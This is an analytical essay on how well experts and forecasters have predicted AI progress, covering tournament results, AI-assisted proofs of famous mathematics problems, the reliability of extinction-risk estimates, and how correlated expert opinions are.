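Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so the rules were hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical forecaster into roughly the top sixth. Weak evidence suggests that the median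 beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. An outsider who wanted to predict the next three years could therefore have done about as well by extending the current trend as by using the tournament's median forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped to compare their median forecasts with the results:

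| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
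| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and SWE-bench is a rare case in which forecasters expected too much. But the forecasters had some help with FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Numbers in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about two-thirds of the ranked participants answered after that announcement. They were starting from 24%, so 40% was a much smaller increase for them than the table suggests.

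The participants were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that people who started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and assumed that revenue would triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. Participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did so.

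Some forecasts for 2026 failed much faster. In late 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and each of the best earlier models had solved one.

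### Were AI company leaders right all along?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared eighteen months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would arrive in six to eighteen months.

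Most of Todd's figures match the original forecasts. He gives a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, but the institute reported 33%. The test's problems change over time, which may explain the difference, and experts underestimated the score on either figure. He also writes that most people had expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. In LEAP's survey, three hours was the public's median forecast for METR's measure with 80% success, while the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The result METR published in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded only the public's forecast, though more than seven months of 2026 remained.

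Superforecasters were not always the most cautious either. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd's ranking fits XPT better than it fits LEAP, where the two groups usually gave similar answers.

Todd's praise for company leaders seems generous compared with the results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades famous predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had failed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth failure was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that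 radiologists would become obsolete. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, which Todd's rule would not. The two assessments are therefore compatible if leaders tend to predict the right events but expect them too early, though five cases are far too few to establish that.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a much more detailed prediction from outside the companies. In its scenario, AI automates its own development and far surpasses people during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. An update put the figure at about 75% by July,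 while Todd, citing a later post by the same team, gives 70% to 90%.

Such figures depend on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75% in February, and their median was 84%. Some of the predictions were too high and others too low. The story had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, against $38 billion for the leading company in the story.

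The team moved its own dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. Some of the boldest forecasters were thus surprised by how fast AI was moving. However, METR's estimate is rough (METR would not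 have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and the new forecast has yet to be tested.

### Who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, over the next 25 years. Until very recently, forecasters disagreed about whether AI would solve another, and several groups had made numerical forecasts.

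The earliest of the recent surveys was ESPAI's 2024 edition. Todd reports that the median researcher in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. LEAP asked a broader question in August and September 2025, which also counted cases where AI "substantially" assisted a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how the 277 experts' probabilities were spread:

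| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% or more |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% or more |

Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. As of November 2025, 230 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed proof. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

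LEAP panelists with high forecasts pointed to the olympiad gold medals and to rising FrontierMath scores. They noted that a computer can check a proof, and thought that better language models, helped by proof-checking software such as Lean, would be enough. Those with low forecasts replied that gifted teenagers solve olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many believed that AI would need an entirely new design before it could produce the deep ideas required. They also pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

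Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. But the president of the Clay Institute said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, said his answer depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median, and said colleagues who hadn't seen Hassabis's statement would see the question very differently. Forecasts therefore varied partly because forecasters had seen different news.

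In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. On 20 November, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, and Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's assistance was certainly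 substantial, but perhaps not the independent work that Metaculus required.

The median ESPAI forecast, made less than two years before the event, was therefore about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had been more optimistic than most LEAP experts about programming, but his 7% was below their median on this question.

LEAP's experts disagreed so widely that some of them were bound to look good. The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how much it mattered which expert an outsider asked. Judged on the mathematics alone, AI had done by 2026 what the experts were asked to forecast for 2040. An expert who said 30% for 2040 would then score (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49, and one who said 81% would score about 0.04. Suppose five experts gave forecasts of 10%, 30%, 60%, 81% and 95%, which roughly match the panel's spread. An outsider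 who followed one of them at random would expect a score of about 0.30, while one who averaged all five would get 0.20. The difference of 0.10 is the variance of the five forecasts. About a third of the expected error therefore came from the experts' disagreement, and the rest came from the group being too cautious on average.

The outcome also gives only modest support to the optimists' general view of AI. For 2040, the upper quartile's probability was 2.7 times the lower quartile's, so an outsider who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give the optimistic one a probability of about 73%. For 2030, the ratio is 5 and the resulting probability is 83%. Multiplying the two ratios would count the same event twice, because a problem solved by 2030 is also solved by 2040.

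In LEAP's official scoring, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after its publication. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025, so the answer for 2027 will be "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave only 2% for that deadline, partly to improve his score. The experts who gave 45% or more came closest to foreseeing what AI would do by then, but they will get the worst scores. The panel's scores could therefore mislead anyone who later uses them to find its best judges of AI.

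### Did forecasters underestimate everything about AI?

XPT's experts and superforecasters, ESPAI's researchers and LEAP's panelists all underestimated how fast AI would improve on at least some important measures, especially in mathematics. These errors probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that forecasters in early 2025 couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He placed many of his own forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The advice to extrapolate from past trends is also less useful in such cases, because a forecaster must first decide which period to extrapolate from.

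Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. A writer in Asterisk thought the short-range forecasts in the 2016 ESPAI at first looked about right. The more recent run of underestimates could end if progress slows.

The record is much less clear on AI's effects. Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, but like most of them, Todd expected AI to have no large effect on employment or total economic output by now, and he says it hasn't. AI Digest's participants overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on effects like these partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmarks produce new scores with every major model, while AI's effect on jobs takes years to appear and is hard to separate from other influences.

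Distant dates are even harder to correct. ESPAI's forecast for mathematics was off by 28 years, but that doesn't justify moving its other dates earlier by the same amount. Mathematics is unusually suited to AI because a computer can check a proof within hours. The forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task includes physical work such as plumbing, and success in mathematics is little evidence of progress there. The recent record is a good reason to expect long-range dates for purely intellectual tasks to be somewhat too late, but nobody can say by how many years.

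### Do accurate forecasters agree about extinction?

XPT was designed partly to find out whether people who predict the near future well hold distinctive views about long-term risks, which would give outsiders a reason to move towards those views. The organisers divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their views on risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

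AI Digest's survey also found that participants who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than those who expected it later, but that the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect high benchmark scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of it.

A lack of correlation in 38 questions, on subjects from hydrogen to bioweapons, doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to judging extinction. The test may be too weak to detect a connection, especially if only skill at predicting AI matters. Yet there is a simple reason why even a perfect record on AI capabilities might not settle the matter. If a catastrophe requires very capable AI, its probability is:

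chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already put the first factor at about 90% for this century. If recent progress made them certain of it, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They disagreed with the concerned group about the second factor, on which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has little direct bearing. Fast progress could still affect the second factor by leaving less time for precautions, but the two camps also disagree about how much.

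More XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters only slightly. The organisers also hope to learn whether people whose five-to-eight-year forecasts prove accurate hold different views about extinction from those whose forecasts don't.

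### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this search for trustworthy forecasters cannot succeed for forecasts of extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they first note that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Governments that restrict what people may do owe them a justification, so a forecaster who wants to influence such policies must be able to give one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to do so.

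Forecasters can estimate a risk from a set of similar cases, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, uses the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

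A tested theory can sometimes replace past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Researchers can use nuclear tests and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for AI risk, because the risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

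A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to draw on can only ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of calling elections correctly would not make someone credible about aliens, and that extinction is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have proved their skill. They also argue mathematically that ordinary scores can hardly detect forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. For example, suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

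F is the better forecaster, but the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and there only slightly. Luck has a far larger effect on their scores. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows in proportion to:

1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score

(The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.) That means about a hundred million forecasts for the first and a trillion for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from experience.

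This conclusion is too strong, because their calculation has F and G forecast different sets of events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 questions would then give a 95% chance that F beats G on either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An organiser could collect that many questions about rare events given enough time, so skill with small probabilities is measurable in principle. But XPT has only 38 settled questions so far across all its subjects, and skill at judging rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

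Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so unsure forecasters may prefer the higher end of their range. XPT's results are some evidence against this, since a community too excited about AI should have overestimated its progress, and the participants underestimated it. But people who underestimate a technology's progress can still exaggerate its dangers.

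The new evidence clearly goes against one of their arguments. They wrote that anyone who puts some trust in XPT's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that specialists forecast worse than trained forecasters. On the settled questions, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the specialists were more accurate on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the most familiar defence of such forecasts, that it makes sense to give a probability to a unique event, and they cite Scott Alexander's case for it. They object that these particular probabilities have no reliable basis, though that could change if somebody developed a good theory.

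A reader of their essay gave a better reply, asking whether uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably make the danger worse. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that do some good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who must justify a policy, but it leaves open how dangerous AI is, and a government that declines to act is still relying on the danger being tolerable.

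Another reader argued that it is unclear what a forecast of extinction from AI assumes people will do to prevent it, a problem that better track records would not solve. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. By contrast, people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that do what they are told. Two experts who agree about the technology may give different figures only because one expects governments to step in and the other doesn't.

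Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where they accept past success as evidence of future success. Narayanan co-authored LEAP's reports, which consist largely of such forecasts. Even these forecasts can mislead when the milestone is easier than its name suggests. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question's detailed terms defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

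## How many independent opinions are there in a crowd of experts?

No one can yet tell from track records whose forecasts of an AI catastrophe to trust, so an outsider may instead look at how many experts hold each view. That number is weaker evidence when the experts did not form their opinions independently. A thousand researchers who read the same papers, or who joined their field because they already held the same opinion, may make the same mistakes and provide hardly more evidence than five people would.

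### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting the majority is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the members' errors are independent, then a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller one's (leaving aside even-sized groups, which can tie). The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

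If three members of a group are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 members is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

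The theorem requires competence on the question being asked, and AI experts may still be wrong more often than not about a particular kind of forecast. If LEAP's experts had voted in 2025 on whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, a large majority would presumably have said no, but AI helped to solve one the next year. Adding another thousand experts would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Nobody knows whether extinction is another such question or, if it is, whether experts worry too much or too little.

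ESPAI's respondents fill in their questionnaires alone, but that isn't enough to make their opinions independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that voters who never influence one another can still go wrong together because they share evidence and ways of thinking. If a benchmark makes AI look more capable than it is, everyone who relies on it will tend to err in the same direction.

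Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a tension between the two conditions, independence and competence. Independence is plausible if we hold the shared evidence fixed, since any remaining differences between voters are then their own. But voters must then be competent whatever that evidence is, even when it is misleading. Suppose the evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each expert is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. A single expert is right 62% of the time overall. A majority of 101 would be right about 80% of the time, compared with about 99% if their errors were independent. More experts would not help, because the majority would still almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

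### What dependent opinions are worth

When experts forecast dates or probabilities, they give estimates rather than votes, and the usual measure of dependence between estimates is the correlation of their errors, r. It is 0 if one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if equally accurate experts always err by the same amount in the same direction.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. In the simplest case, n experts give unbiased estimates, all their errors have the same variance V, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of the experts' average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rV, divided by n²:

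variance of the average = [nV + n(n − 1)rV] / n² = V[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of k independent experts would have a variance of V/k. If the two variances are equal, then:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This k is the effective number of opinions. It grows very slowly once a crowd has more than a few members:

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
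| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However large the group, its effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.2, a thousand experts are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the last 990 add only 1.4 to that number. Averaging cannot remove the part of the error that all the experts have in common, just as it cannot remove a shared bias.

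Evidence from a crowd weakens accordingly. In an earlier example, 60 out of 100 independent experts called a technology dangerous, and the combined likelihood ratio was 1.5^20, or about 3,300. If r is 0.2, the 100 opinions are worth about five independent ones. As a rough guide, the surplus of 20 votes is then worth about one vote, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

Real experts differ in accuracy and in how strongly their errors correlate. They form camps, and errors are more alike within a camp than between camps. A hundred members of one camp with r at 0.6 provide as much information as 1.7 independent experts. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise the total to 2.7, if the combined forecast gives that person enough weight. The formula also assumes that the estimates are unbiased. A shared bias of unknown size has the same effect as a higher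 correlation.

### How large is the correlation?

Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) says that most mathematical methods for combining expert judgments assume the experts are independent. But experts' judgments appear to be correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists average correlations of 0.60 among managers and sales staff who forecast advertising at Time magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

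These are correlations between the experts' judgments, however, and the formula needs correlations between their errors. Two perfect forecasters would always agree, so their judgments would be perfectly correlated even though they made no errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with the true values. The 698 experts in his data, from 40 panels, had each given a range of likely values for quantities in their own fields, and he looked at where in each range the true value fell. These positions correlate if, for example, two experts tend to guess too low on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.39. In the formula, that would make a crowd of any size worth at most 2.6 independent experts.

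Cooke also found that larger panels' average forecasts were no more accurate than smaller panels', measured by percentage error. A few enormous errors dominate that measure, so it may hide some benefit of size. Agreement within a panel did not predict its accuracy either. Experts who agreed with the rest of their panel about which values were plausible tended to be more accurate than their colleagues when the panel was accurate overall, and less accurate when it was not.

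None of these panels forecast the long-run future of AI. The Millennium Prize question allows a crude check, because r is roughly the fraction of squared error that the whole group shares. In the earlier example with five typical LEAP forecasts for 2040, that fraction was about two-thirds, which would make any crowd worth about 1.5 experts. But that was one question with a surprising answer. On RE-Bench, AI Digest's participants had almost no shared error, because their median was nearly exact. A reliable estimate of r would need many settled questions, and *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* points out that estimating correlations from a short record adds errors of its own. For extinction there is no record, so any value of r is a guess, though 0.2 seems modest for people who work in the same field and argue about the same scenarios.

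### Why experts make the same mistakes

AI forecasters mostly use the same public information: METR's time horizons, a few dozen benchmarks, AI companies' announcements and some widely read essays. They may interpret it differently, but this adds less independence than one might expect. Broomell and Budescu built a model in which each expert forms an opinion by weighting several pieces of information. Over most of the model's range, agreement between experts depended more on how correlated the pieces of information were than on how similarly the experts weighted them.

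In a test of the model, 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts judged how valuable players were from a few statistics. When the statistics were closely related (an average correlation of 0.74), the correlation between participants' judgments was 0.88. When the statistics were less closely related (0.27), it was 0.61. AI benchmark scores tend to rise together because a better AI model usually does better on most benchmarks. A forecaster who watches mathematics scores and another who watches programming scores therefore have less independent evidence than they may think.

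Forecasters also listen to the same prominent people. Dan Mayland's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, for example, depended heavily on how seriously he took a remark by Demis Hassabis. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a model in which everyone copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If each follower copies the leader with probability c, and followers and leader are equally accurate, the correlation between two followers is c², because their errors are correlated only when both copy. When c is about 45%, the correlation is 0.2, so a thousand researchers could judge for themselves more than half the time and still provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

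Training, employers and friends have similar effects. Machine-learning researchers learn from the same textbooks and tend to share ideas of what counts as good evidence. Colleagues at a company see the same unpublished results and have similar reasons to hope its technology works. Friends who discuss AI mainly with one another, as XPT's most worried participants may have done, hear the same arguments and miss the same objections. Dissenters can form such circles too, so their opinions aren't necessarily independent.

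### Do numbers count when people copy one another?

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion adds any evidence when its holder took it from someone else. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice choosing between two experts should side with the one who has more support. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement doesn't make the guru more credible, however many followers there are. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

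In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add nothing. He argues that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey (2013) made a related case, distinguishing people who parrot a source from people who rely on it "autonomously", for instance by checking its reliability or comparing its claims with what they already know. An opinion held autonomously can be worth something even though it came from someone else.

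Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses Lackey's argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Suppose Beth answers five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly. If Chad copies her blindly, an onlooker who sees that both gave the same answer should be 83% confident in it, the same as if only Beth had answered. If Chad checks her answers and corrects half of her mistakes without changing any right answers, the onlooker should be 91% confident. If Chad works alone and is as good as Beth, the figure is 96%. The likelihood ratios for Chad's agreement in these three cases are 1, 2 and 5.

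Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if an outsider who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty. By this test, the parrot's opinion adds nothing but the checker's does. The test also applies to people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it walks, using a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody misapplies. They will all give the same answer, so their agreement supports it no better than one person's judgment would. Similarly, a thousand forecasters who separately extend METR's trend line to 2030 provide little more evidence than one forecaster who does so.

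Lackey's hardest case for this account is somebody who makes sure that a source is generally reliable, then copies its answer without checking it. That person does seem to provide extra evidence. Barnett replies that the evidence comes from the favourable verdict on the source, and would be just as good if the person had fallen ill before copying the answer. This seems right, and it preserves what is sensible in Lackey's view. If a researcher adopts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk, an outsider should ask how likely the researcher was to reject it if it was wrong. A researcher who had carefully examined Hinton's reasons might well have rejected it, but one who repeats whatever Hinton says would not have.

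### Selection by engagement

Experts can also share an error because of how they became experts. In the blog post "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?", the economist Philip Trammell considers people who investigate an unusual claim and judge the strength of each argument with some random error. Those who find the first arguments weak lose interest, while those who find them plausible read on and hear the replies to their objections. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well may believe the claim, even if most people would reject it after hearing all the arguments.

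Suppose 1,000 people hear a bad argument that comes in three rounds. Two hundred of them are receptive for reasons unrelated to the argument's quality, perhaps a taste for speculation, and each has a 90% chance of finding each round convincing. The other 800 have a 20% chance. Anyone who finds a round unconvincing stops there.

| Round | People who hear it | People who find it convincing | Share |
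|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |
| 2 | 340 | 194 | 57% |
| 3 | 194 | 152 | 78% |

Only 15% of the original thousand accept the whole argument, but 78% of those who heard all of it do. Nobody has been dishonest, and the believers can truthfully say that most of their critics never heard the whole argument.

Now suppose the argument is good, so that the receptive people have a 95% chance of finding each round convincing and the others have a 60% chance. The shares become 67%, 70% and 73%. Support among the best-informed is slightly lower than it was for the bad argument, because more of the unreceptive people stayed to listen. With different numbers the good argument could come out ahead, but the opinion of those who know an argument best can be a poor guide to its quality. The share who find the first round convincing is much more informative here, at 34% for the bad argument and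 67% for the good one.

Trammell adds that the believers will feel especially secure if the argument has many steps. Suppose it has five, and each person independently has an 80% chance of accepting each one. Only about 33% of people (0.8^5) will accept all five. Yet whichever step a sceptic rejects, 80% of people will accept it. Believers can therefore find majority support against every objection, even though two-thirds of people reject the argument.

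Selection of this kind doesn't show that a claim is false, since nearly everyone who studies evolution in depth also accepts it. But many students have to take a course in evolution whether or not they find it plausible, and biologists can test the theory against fossils and genes. Machine-learning researchers don't have to study the case that AI could cause human extinction, and there is no comparable test of it.

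Trammell would fix this by choosing people at random and having them hear all the arguments. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 came close to doing this with its 11 sceptics, who hardly changed their estimates. This is some evidence that more engagement would not convert the typical sceptic. But the organisers had picked these sceptics for their scepticism, so they were probably harder to convince than a random sample.

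### What Field's survey found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts' beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of these, 111 responded, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The percentages suggest that there were only about eight safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

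In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Many did not know AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, like staying switched on. The results show that 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract instead says that only 21% had heard of it.

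Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

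The correlation is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and the few safety researchers could have produced most of it. They scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on whether risks are overstated. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people in a safety fellowship, these two differences would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. It would help to know the correlation among the academics alone.

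Even a strong correlation between knowledge and concern could have several explanations. Researchers who learn about instrumental convergence may become concerned because they realise that an off switch is not enough. People who already worry about AI may learn more because they have more reason to read about it. Or both may come from something else, such as having friends in the AI safety community. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but few outsiders would conclude that ignorance of astrology causes doubt about it.

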